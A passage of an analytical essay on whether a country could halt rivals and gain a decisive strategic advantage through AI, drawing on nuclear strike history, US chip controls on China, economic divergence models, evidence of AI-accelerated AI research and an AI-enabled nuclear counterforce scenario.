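In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. It destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports. American agencies had thought that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes they raised this to between nine months and a year, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources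 say* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials. The gain was therefore somewhere between three and nine months. (These are estimates of how long Iran would need if it decided to build a bomb, and Iran denies wanting one.)

A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026. By early May the estimate had not changed, partly because American forces concentrated on other targets and partly because few nuclear targets remained that they could easily hit. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the nuclear material is probably in deep underground sites that American munitions cannot penetrate. The material includes some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

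The strikes also made it harder to see what Iran was doing. By November 2026, Iran had not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) back into any of the bombed sites. The day before the bombing began, Iran had told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

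Some evidence suggests that Iran is rebuilding underground. Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain in the autumn of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). Israel has an interest in making this claim, but Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, independently found more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year, though satellite images cannot show what is inside the mountain.

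Two wars against Iran, a much weaker country, have added months to the time it would need to build a nuclear bomb, and the countries that fought them now know less about how long that would take. Iran may still be discouraged, short of specialists, or unable to use what it has hidden, but nobody outside the country can be confident either way.

### Chip controls on China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it has tightened the rules several times since. Of existing policies, these controls come closest to an attempt to halt a rival's progress in AI, although their official aims are narrower.

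The controls have greatly affected the supply of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, generously, that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, its total computing power would fall relative to that of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A relative halt would look like this, with Huawei making five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025 but falling further behind Nvidia.

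The real numbers may be lower, because AI chips need a type of fast memory that China can't yet make in quantity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reaches a similar result using a different method. Its best guess, which it calls highly uncertain, is that Chinese memory output in 2026 would be enough for about 600,000 AI chips, or 30% of the two million the Council projects.

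China has got around part of the shortage by using chips in other countries. A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the rule restricts exports to foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Even Chinese analysts quoted in state media expect tighter rules to partly constrain access to advanced computing (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

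Critics say the controls will backfire, much as the Osirak raid did. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they limit China's access to the best technology in the short term but encourage a more urgent and unified effort to do without foreign suppliers. Anthropic replies that China was spending enormous sums on its chip industry years before the controls began, and that its chipmakers are still stuck. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with Chinese laboratories and lobbies for the controls, but it is right about the timing. If China was already trying about as hard as it could, the controls cannot raise k much.

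The two sides may disagree because they are considering different dates. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows towards 2030, after which weaker chip designs and manufacturing would matter more. A state that needs to halt its rival only until 2028 could be satisfied with these controls, but it would have no reason to be if it needed the halt to last until 2040.

Having fewer chips has not stopped Chinese AI either. Chinese models are only some months behind American ones. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers, gaps in the controls and the copying of American models' outputs. It doubts that better algorithms can make up for missing chips for long, because researchers need chips to discover and test them. So far, though, the United States has severely restricted one input, chips, but has held back China's AI models much less. It also depends on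 Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese cooperation, so it cannot quite do this alone.

### Counting attacks on nuclear programmes

Single cases can mislead, so after Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Fuhrmann and his co-author Sarah Kreps listed every known strike on nuclear facilities since 1941. They also listed every known case in which a state seriously considered a strike but decided against it. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) summarises the results for a general audience.

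In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied why states attacked other states' nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000. They found that a history of violent conflict between two states makes an attack much more likely, and a later team that reran their code and data got the same estimate. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers in general, though Fuhrmann thinks it did in particular cases, including American plans against China and North Korea.

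*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime strikes were less effective because bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to building a bomb, when international law gives the attacker the least justification.

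The finding about peacetime rests on two Israeli raids, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Braut-Hegghammer's account makes the first look less like a success. States presumably attack more often when they expect it to work, so past strikes may have worked better on average than a strike on a harder target would. The study also covers only force against facilities, so its results can't be applied to embargoes, treaties or attacks on scientists.

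In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. An attack did come, but only after the two countries had exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, so it fits their explanation better than their forecast. Their reasons for doubting that an attack would achieve much have held up well. Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had enough expertise of its own to rebuild.

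Almost all past attacks on nuclear programmes were against states that were much weaker than the attacker or already at war with it. President Kennedy considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither went ahead. So no great power has attacked another's nuclear programme in peacetime to stop that rival from becoming stronger later.

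### Has any halt lasted without occupation or consent?

| Attempt | Actors covered | How complete | How long | Cost to own progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of German research, 1945–55 | One defeated country | Nearly complete in banned fields | About ten years, then a promise | Negative: gained scientists |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All states, on paper | Complete, on paper | Never began | High: US would have given up its national programme |
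| CoCom, 1949–94 | Soviet bloc and China | Partial | 44 years | Low: lost exports |
| Osirak, 1981 | Iraq | One reactor | Iraq near a bomb after ten years | Very low |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Iran | About a ninth of the centrifuges at one plant | Months | Very low |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025–26 | Iran | Known enrichment plants, but not the uranium stock | An estimated three to nine months added | Low for research, though it took two wars |
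| Chip controls, 2022 onwards | China and other embargoed countries | Severe for chips, limited for AI models | Four years so far | Low: lost sales |

Lasting halts required control of the territory or the agreement of its government, and often both. Germany was occupied, and West Germany later promised not to make nuclear weapons. Iraq's nuclear programme ended after 1991, when its defeated government accepted UN inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq obstructed them for years, but American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that it had not restarted the programme. South Africa dismantled its bombs voluntarily around 1990, and Libya gave up its weapons programme in a deal with the United States and Britain in 2003.

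Syria is the best candidate for an exception. Israel destroyed the reactor at al Kibar in September 2007, without occupying territory or seeking Syria's agreement, and Syria is not known to have built another before its government fell in 2024. The apparent halt lasted 17 years, but Syria had only one main facility, built with North Korean help, and the civil war that began in 2011 left little money for reactors. Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that a strike is most likely to end a programme at this early stage, when the government may decide that starting again costs too much. A rival near the front of a technology race is well past that stage and less likely to make that decision.

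A rival's consent to stop is not reliable either. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production but tested a nuclear bomb 12 years later. Bombing also does not reliably produce consent. In July 2026, American intelligence analysts judged that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

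### Would a much larger gap change this?

None of these states had the kind of lead that people expect from advanced AI. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that such a lead could matter a great deal to an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power. The defender can build tunnels and decoys, but an attacker with much better AI research could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next. The same reasoning should apply to a leader trying to find and destroy a rival's laboratories.

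The record gives this some support. Many attempts failed because the attacker could not find a site or could not reach it. The United States missed Iraqi facilities in 1991 because it did not know about them, and in 2026 its bombs could not penetrate Iran's deepest tunnels. Better sensors and weapons could solve both problems. But the gap between the United States and Iran was already enormous, so a general lead is not enough. The leader must be ahead in the specific technologies needed to find and destroy hidden sites, and must have had time to build them in quantity. Pimpale himself expects that faster AI research would eventually have to wait for physical experiments.

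The nuclear cases may also understate what a leader could do. The bomb is 80 years old and Iran's basic centrifuge design dates from the 1970s, so the attackers were trying to keep a country from reaching a fixed, old level of technology. A relative halt requires less, since the rival need only stay behind a frontier that keeps moving. The chip controls are a better comparison, and China's share of computing power seems to be shrinking even as its factories improve. But a rival's deterrent may depend on the kind of old technology that states have found difficult to suppress.

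AI could be easier to halt than nuclear weapons, because the best chips come from a supply chain with very few producers. It could also be harder, because anyone who steals a finished model can copy it very easily. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as open questions how long a country would take to start producing AI chips by itself, and which levers exist besides chips and the security of AI projects. If no other levers exist, a halt in AI imposed without occupying the rival or getting its consent would last about as long as the rival takes to build its own chip industry.

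## Continuing one's own progress and keeping the lead

Stopping a rival for a few years is worth little if the leader makes no progress in that time, so the working definition also requires the leader to continue its own development. Even then, the leader may not stay ahead. British industry kept improving its machines throughout the nineteenth century, and the United States and Germany still caught up. A lead grows when being ahead helps the leader advance faster, and it shrinks when followers can copy more cheaply than the leader can invent.

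### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

The model behind Sytsma's idea of a decisive economic advantage tracks the gaps between two economies in technology (how good each side's AI is), deployment (how much work the AI does), hardware (the chips, data centres and power it runs on) and ordinary capital such as factories. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so doubling a gap squares the ratio. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

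Write x for the technology gap, z for deployment, h for hardware and y for income. They change each year as follows:

- Technology: dx/dt = φ + λ_x·x + β·z
- Deployment: dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λ_z·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λ_h·h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| λ_x | If negative, how fast the technology gap closes as knowledge spreads; if positive, how fast it feeds itself because better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
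| λ_z | How fast the deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | How fast the hardware gap closes as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider deployment improves the technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage slows deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
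| μ | How readily extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

If investment responds to productivity at once, the income gap y is x + z. If it responds slowly, the leader builds its extra factories later, and the gap takes longer to widen. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z in the technology equation, because a company learns only from the AI it runs.

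Sytsma based the range for λ_z on the spread of smartphones and the range for λ_h on the time it takes to build chip plants and data centres. Nobody has data on β or ρ for artificial general intelligence, so he let them vary from no effect to a very strong one.

The head starts fade after 3 to 24 months. They determine the size of the gap at that point, and the other terms determine whether the gap grows afterward.

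### Divergence, fast and slow

Suppose the head start is over, hardware is plentiful and λ_x is negative, so that technology spreads to the follower. A technology gap x widens the deployment gap by ρx a year, while the follower's own adoption narrows it by |λ_z|z. These balance when z = ρx/|λ_z|. Through learning, a deployment gap of that size adds βρx/|λ_z| a year to the technology gap, and diffusion removes |λ_x|x. The gap therefore grows if

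βρ > λ_x·λ_z

The gap grows if learning from deployment, multiplied by the deployment that quality brings, exceeds the product of the two damping terms. Sytsma calls this loop, in which deployment improves quality and quality brings more deployment, the development flywheel. If λ_x is positive, the gap grows even without the flywheel.

The condition leaves open how fast the gap grows. Once the head start is over, the log gap settles into a yearly growth rate of

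½[λ_x + λ_z + √((λ_x − λ_z)² + 4βρ)]

For example, let λ_x be −0.15 and λ_z be −0.20, so that their product is 0.03. The leader starts with 1.5 times the follower's income, and technology and deployment each account for half of the log gap. Investment responds immediately.

| β and ρ (each) | βρ | Yearly growth of the log gap | Income ratio after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
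| 0.1 | 0.01 | −7% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.7% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% | 7.9 | about 37,000 | meaningless |

A lead can reinforce itself for decades without becoming decisive. When β and ρ are both 0.2, the economies diverge, but the log gap takes about 26 years to double, and the leader would need about 90 years to become a hundred times as rich as the follower. When both are 0.5, the log gap doubles in about two years, and the leader becomes a hundred times as rich in seven and a half.

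The equations are no longer useful when they produce a figure like 37,000, because they are linear and their parameters never change. Sytsma points out that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap would level off at some very large size instead of growing without limit.

### Buying the lead with hardware

A shortage of chips or electricity might seem to help the follower, since it prevents the leader from deploying AI as widely as it would like. But a richer leader can also buy more hardware. When hardware is the limit, and λ_x is still negative, the gap grows if

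βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ)

The leader earns more, so it builds more data centres and runs more AI, and what it learns from this raises its earnings again. With λ_x = −0.15, λ_h = −0.20 and β = 0.5, the condition for the gap to widen only just holds when μ is 0.05, and the log gap takes about 85 years to double. When μ is 0.1, it takes seven years. Sytsma equates a μ of 0.1 with each year spending about a tenth of national output on AI infrastructure, which he compares to a wartime mobilisation.

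### What the simulations can support

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain parameters at random and simulating each pair of economies for 20 years. He labelled a run "DEA-100" if the gap was growing and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To get that far ahead from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower over the 20 years. If it then put a tenth of its output into hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire annual output.

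About a fifth of the runs converged, regardless of how long the head start lasted. Between 39% and 62% reached DEA-100, and this share rose with longer head starts and faster investment. In the rest, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ_x, so it would be a mistake to read them as probabilities. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, meaning that AI progress fed on itself by assumption. All of those runs diverge, and roughly 78% of them reached DEA-100, against about 5% of the others. They account for 1,942 of the 2,024 DEA-100 cases. Of the remaining 82 cases, 80 depended on hardware reinvestment and only two on the development flywheel, because deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage first.

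So nearly everything depends on whether λ_x is positive, and Sytsma's upper limit for it rests on a rough calculation. He assumes that software progress runs at 1.4 a year in log terms and that automated research would make it four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. He also assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. Multiplying 3 × 1.4 × ½ × ¼ gives about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. But a leader that is four times as fast adds the same amount to the log gap every year, whereas a positive λ_x means the gap grows in proportion to its current size. That requires the speed-up to increase as the leader pulls further ahead.

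### When a follower can still respond

Sytsma also tested what happens if a follower responds once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and its hardware growth. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely the leader can sell and deploy its AI. The table gives the share of DEA-100 outcomes that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

| Policy | λ_x | Weak | Medium | Strong |
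|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Positive | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Ecosystem containment | Positive | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Full-stack denial | Negative | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Negative | 10% | 15% | 19% |

A follower has less time when AI progress feeds on itself (a positive λ_x). Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years to a hundredfold gap (DEA-100) with this feedback, compared with 14.5 years without it. With this feedback, even strong denial delays the gap by only a little over a year, though it works in about a quarter of cases if it starts much earlier.

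Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this for self-reinforcing research, but less well for the other cases, where tripling the strength of denial raised its success rate from 30% to 93%. Those percentages come from only about 80 runs. It is also unclear how the follower would carry out the denial. Full-stack denial includes controls on advanced chips, which the leader now imposes on the follower. A country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose them only if it controlled something the rival could not replace.

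Sytsma explains that the model is idealised in other ways. In the model, AI can do any human job equally well and always does what its owners intend. Each economy makes a single good with a single kind of hardware, and new inventions arrive smoothly. There are no alliances or third countries, and the two economies do not explicitly trade goods. Some of these simplifications exaggerate the leader's advantage and others may understate it. For example, a leading company might use its market power to lock in customers, which the model does not allow.

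A much higher income does not necessarily give the leader the ability to stop a rival. A hundredfold income gap would probably bring the follower to a halt relative to the leader, but it would not prevent the follower from building an older, dangerous technology, as North Korea did with the nuclear bomb.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson reached a similar idea with simpler mathematics in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For a long time rich economies have grown roughly exponentially, and if two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. AI that can do all human work could alter this. A country could turn output into more AI workers and robots, which produce more output, so growth would get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson represents this with

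Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is the same for everyone. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose one bloc starts at 60 and growing at 30% a year, and the rest of the world starts at 40 and growing at 20%. Three years later the bloc is at 600 and the rest of the world at 100, and the bloc's share of output has risen from 60% to 86%. (Four months after that the formula gives the bloc infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.)

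If countries trade freely, the relevant economy is the whole trading bloc. A country with a quarter of world output, like the United States, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the rest traded among themselves. Davidson therefore thinks the leader needs more than half of world output. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that something similar would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives a share of 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

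A leader that stopped trading would lose output, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson thinks it might accept a temporary loss, perhaps even a threefold one, if growth afterwards was fast enough to make up for it. He also points out that coalitions may be hard to form. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first coalition. He expects a shared ideology, or a single government with control over its own territory, to overcome the problem.

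Davidson worries most about copying, because followers can buy, reverse-engineer or steal technology that the leader had to invent. Other countries also have most of the world's factories and workers, so American AI companies would compete to sell them advice on building robots, and many of the robots would end up abroad. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, since each blocked sale makes the leader poorer in the short run.

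The working definition treats stopping others and continuing one's own development as separate requirements, but in Davidson's argument the leader pulls away only if it can already stop others from copying its technology. Protecting the technology also reduces the leader's growth somewhat. A government could fail to meet the definition by keeping its secrets so tightly that its own companies could not make money from them.

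### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

If progress everywhere became fast enough, a leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage without an intelligence explosion or half the world's output. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. A lead of three years should therefore be enough if progress were 10 times faster, and about four months if it were 100 times faster. Technology projects often have leads of that length. He gave a chance of at least 30% that one project would become able to take over the world in this way.

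A project must hide its discoveries to keep such a lead. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use public discoveries and its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets advances fastest, even though the rest of the world invents more in total. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions. Wealthy backers could also support a project for years while it sold nothing.

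Kokotajlo later wrote that the original argument "made a big mistake" by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rival discovers 1,000 ideas a year and the project's lead falls to less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas, which it will struggle to collect if most of its progress comes from public research. A leader needs less of a lead in time when progress is faster, but its existing lead also shrinks.

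He still thought a decisive advantage was possible in a slow takeoff, for instance if a single company did 30% of the research that mattered. That seems right, but a general speed-up cannot produce the advantage by itself, because the leader has to speed up more than everyone else.

### How technology reaches the follower

Followers have several ways to keep up in AI. They can learn from what the leader publishes, sometimes from only a hint. Davidson says that when OpenAI announced o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, one published graph made such systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then copied and improved American training techniques to make its R1 model, released in January 2025. Employees can change jobs or pass on secrets, and hackers can steal the finished model.

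Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They only need to be able to query the stronger model, so any company that sells public access to its AI is exposed. The company can try to detect suspicious customers, or keep its best model for internal use and give up the income. Distillation also gives the follower some of what the leader learned from its millions of users. In Sytsma's terms, distillation makes λ_x more negative and lets the follower share in the benefits of β.

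Faster diffusion would change the results of the worked example considerably. Sytsma took his lower limit for λ_x from studies of how quickly research knowledge loses its value. Even at that limit, a technology gap takes over two years to halve, and AI software may well spread faster. If λ_x were −1, so that the gap halved in about eight months, the economies would converge with β and ρ at 0.2. With both at 0.5, they would still diverge, but the log gap would take 17 years to double instead of two.

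Copying a model does not give a follower the hardware to run it for a billion people. Sytsma makes this point about DeepSeek, whose efficiency closed much of the gap in capability but not the gaps in deployment or infrastructure.

### How large the American lead is

The United States leads China by only months in AI models but by far more in computing power. Comparisons of released models may understate the lead in models, because the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones.

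"Months behind" is a poor measure when the pace of progress is changing. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind an American one and both advance at the same rate. If only the American laboratory doubles its pace, then after a year the Chinese laboratory will need another 18 months to reach the level its rival has already reached. If both double their pace, the gap in capability stays the same, but the delay falls to three months. If the delay instead stayed at six months, the gap in capability would have doubled.

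### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The leading American laboratories seem to be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

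Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the current pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

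Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could "accelerate other AI developers". This makes the estimate harder to check. Kokotajlo expected leading projects to keep the discoveries that help them advance, and the removal is a small example of this.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI as the plausible cause. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expects from future models. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, since one doubling cannot show whether the next will come sooner.

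OpenAI's evidence is more uneven. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. In November, it reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

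If agents do half the tasks but people still have to do the slowest ones, research speeds up by much less than the success rates suggest. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures. Output counts can also overstate the speedup. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from this that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, but he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

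### What would show a self-reinforcing lead

These findings make a positive λ_x more plausible but don't establish it, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with its competitors. A lead grows only if the leader gains more speed than its followers, and gains still more as it gets further ahead. OpenAI reports a similar acceleration, which suggests that at least two American companies are benefiting and that neither is necessarily pulling ahead of the other. Nobody has published a comparable study of a Chinese laboratory.

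Such a study would be the most useful evidence. If the Chinese laboratory had also doubled its pace, the speed-up would not be widening the gap. If it had sped up by only 20%, and the difference grew over the following year, the lead would probably be compounding. The measurements would have to keep up with the models, which is becoming difficult, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

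Another useful test would come if an American company kept its best model to itself for a year. If Chinese models then fell further behind, that would suggest they had depended on distillation and that the leader could widen the gap by selling less. If they kept pace, secrecy would help the leader much less than Kokotajlo hoped.

Sytsma's model suggests examining how a leader funds its hardware. A leader whose AI earnings pay for a growing share of its data centres is starting a reinvestment loop. If investors are paying in the hope of future earnings, the growth may stop when they lose patience. China's falling share of computing power is weak evidence that the United States has such a loop, because export controls are holding that share down. The US lead is self-reinforcing only if it would keep growing after the controls ended, which is unlikely to be tested because the United States does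 not intend to end them.

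## Whether the advantage survives nuclear retaliation

A leader could be a hundred times as rich as its rival and still lose its largest cities to that rival's missiles. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's output. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on matters it cares about enough. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed these limits on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy argued that a contest between nuclear powers depends less on who is stronger than on who will run the greater risk of nuclear war.

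A rival's second strike is the hardest test for a DSA because the leader has to succeed almost completely, while the rival needs only partial success. A leader that wants to slow a rival's research can miss half the laboratories and try again next year, but to disarm a nuclear power it has to destroy or stop nearly every weapon at once, in an operation it can never rehearse against the real target.

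The working definition requires a halt that holds whatever the rival does, including nuclear retaliation. The leader will not face retaliation if the rival never thinks the halt is worth a nuclear war, and China has not threatened one over chip controls. But a government that expects to fall permanently behind may decide that its survival is at stake.

### What deterrence depends on

Mutual deterrence works only if the rival's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, enough of their weapons survive the first strike and get through defenses, and the damage matters to the attacker. An attacker that could reliably remove any one of these conditions would not have to worry about the others.

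An attack that kills a rival's leaders or cuts their communications can leave the rival unable to retaliate. Nuclear states prepare for this with duplicate networks and command bunkers as deep as 700 metres. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the captain opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy describes as automatic. According to Pimpale, it only passed the authority to launch to a bunker, where people would decide. Soviet planners had considered full automation and thought it too likely to start a war by accident.

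Willingness to retaliate is harder to judge. Suppose a first strike destroys most of a country's weapons but spares its cities. The surviving leaders could fire what they have left, but the attacker could then destroy the cities too. Some leaders would retaliate anyway and others might surrender, and an attacker cannot know in advance which it faces.

The damage also has to matter to the attacker. A government already at war would probably accept more of it than one at peace.

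### Pimpale's disarming strike

In his study of counterforce strikes (attacks on an opponent's weapons and command systems, meant to prevent retaliation), Pimpale examines whether a lead in AI could break these conditions. He considers the years 2032 to 2038, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. Russia has no significant AI industry and appears only as a target. The leader's AI can do almost all routine office work and most programming, but is not necessarily superintelligent.

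In this scenario, AI breaks deterrence indirectly, by making satellites, sensors and interceptors much cheaper to design and produce. Pimpale argues that the necessary technologies are already known, and that states have not used them to disarm a rival because they cost too much or take too long to build at the required scale.

For the strike to work, the leader must destroy the missiles in fixed silos before the rival can launch them. It must also find most of the rival's submarines, along with its mobile launchers (trucks that carry long-range missiles) if these have left their bases. Missile defence must then stop whatever survives. Pimpale thinks the strike is most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, because Russia and China then keep their launchers in garrisons and only a few submarines at sea. In a crisis, when a government might most want to attempt the strike, it is harder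 because the launchers disperse and more submarines go to sea.

Missile defence is central to the plan because nobody can count on finding every enemy nuclear weapon. The United States has 44 interceptors for use against long-range missiles, and each has about a 55% chance of stopping an incoming warhead. Pimpale would add thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in orbit. The orbital interceptors would hit missiles soon after launch, before they release their warheads. President Trump's proposed missile shield, Golden Dome, includes orbital interceptors, but they do not exist yet (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

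The number is so large because a satellite in low orbit is over the wrong part of the world most of the time. Pimpale estimates that it takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit to have one in the right place for a single launch, so it would take 100,000 to stop ten missiles that a submarine fires in quick succession. Chinese missile submarines carry 12 missiles and the main Russian ones carry 16, so by this estimate even 100,000 interceptors could not stop all the missiles from one submarine.

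Pimpale puts the cost at about $20 billion, half for launches and half for the interceptors. He assumes that launching a kilogram costs $100, compared with about $1,600 today, and that an interceptor costs about $100,000, compared with roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million in today's money for a similar American design of the 1980s. At today's launch price and the 1980s interceptor cost, the total would be between $250 billion and $310 billion. A superpower could pay even that over several years, but the total leaves out the ground-based layer, new sensors and the replacement of old satellites. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, think a defence that looked even remotely effective on paper would cost hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars.

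Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to build all this once it has a sufficient lead in AI. This period is its breakout time, and the lead has to last at least that long.

The study is qualitative. Much of the information for a proper calculation is secret, and Pimpale gives no probability that the strike would succeed.

Some of Pimpale's assumptions about AI are already out of date. He assumed that AI in 2026 could do software tasks that last about an hour, and expected it to manage tasks of several days in the early 2030s. By late 2026 the leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also repeated the common view that AI lacks creativity in research, but AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics. The design work could therefore become cheap well before 2032. The rest of the scenario would not speed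 up as much, because Pimpale expects factory production and the rate of rocket launches to limit how quickly missile defences can be built.

### How many missiles get through

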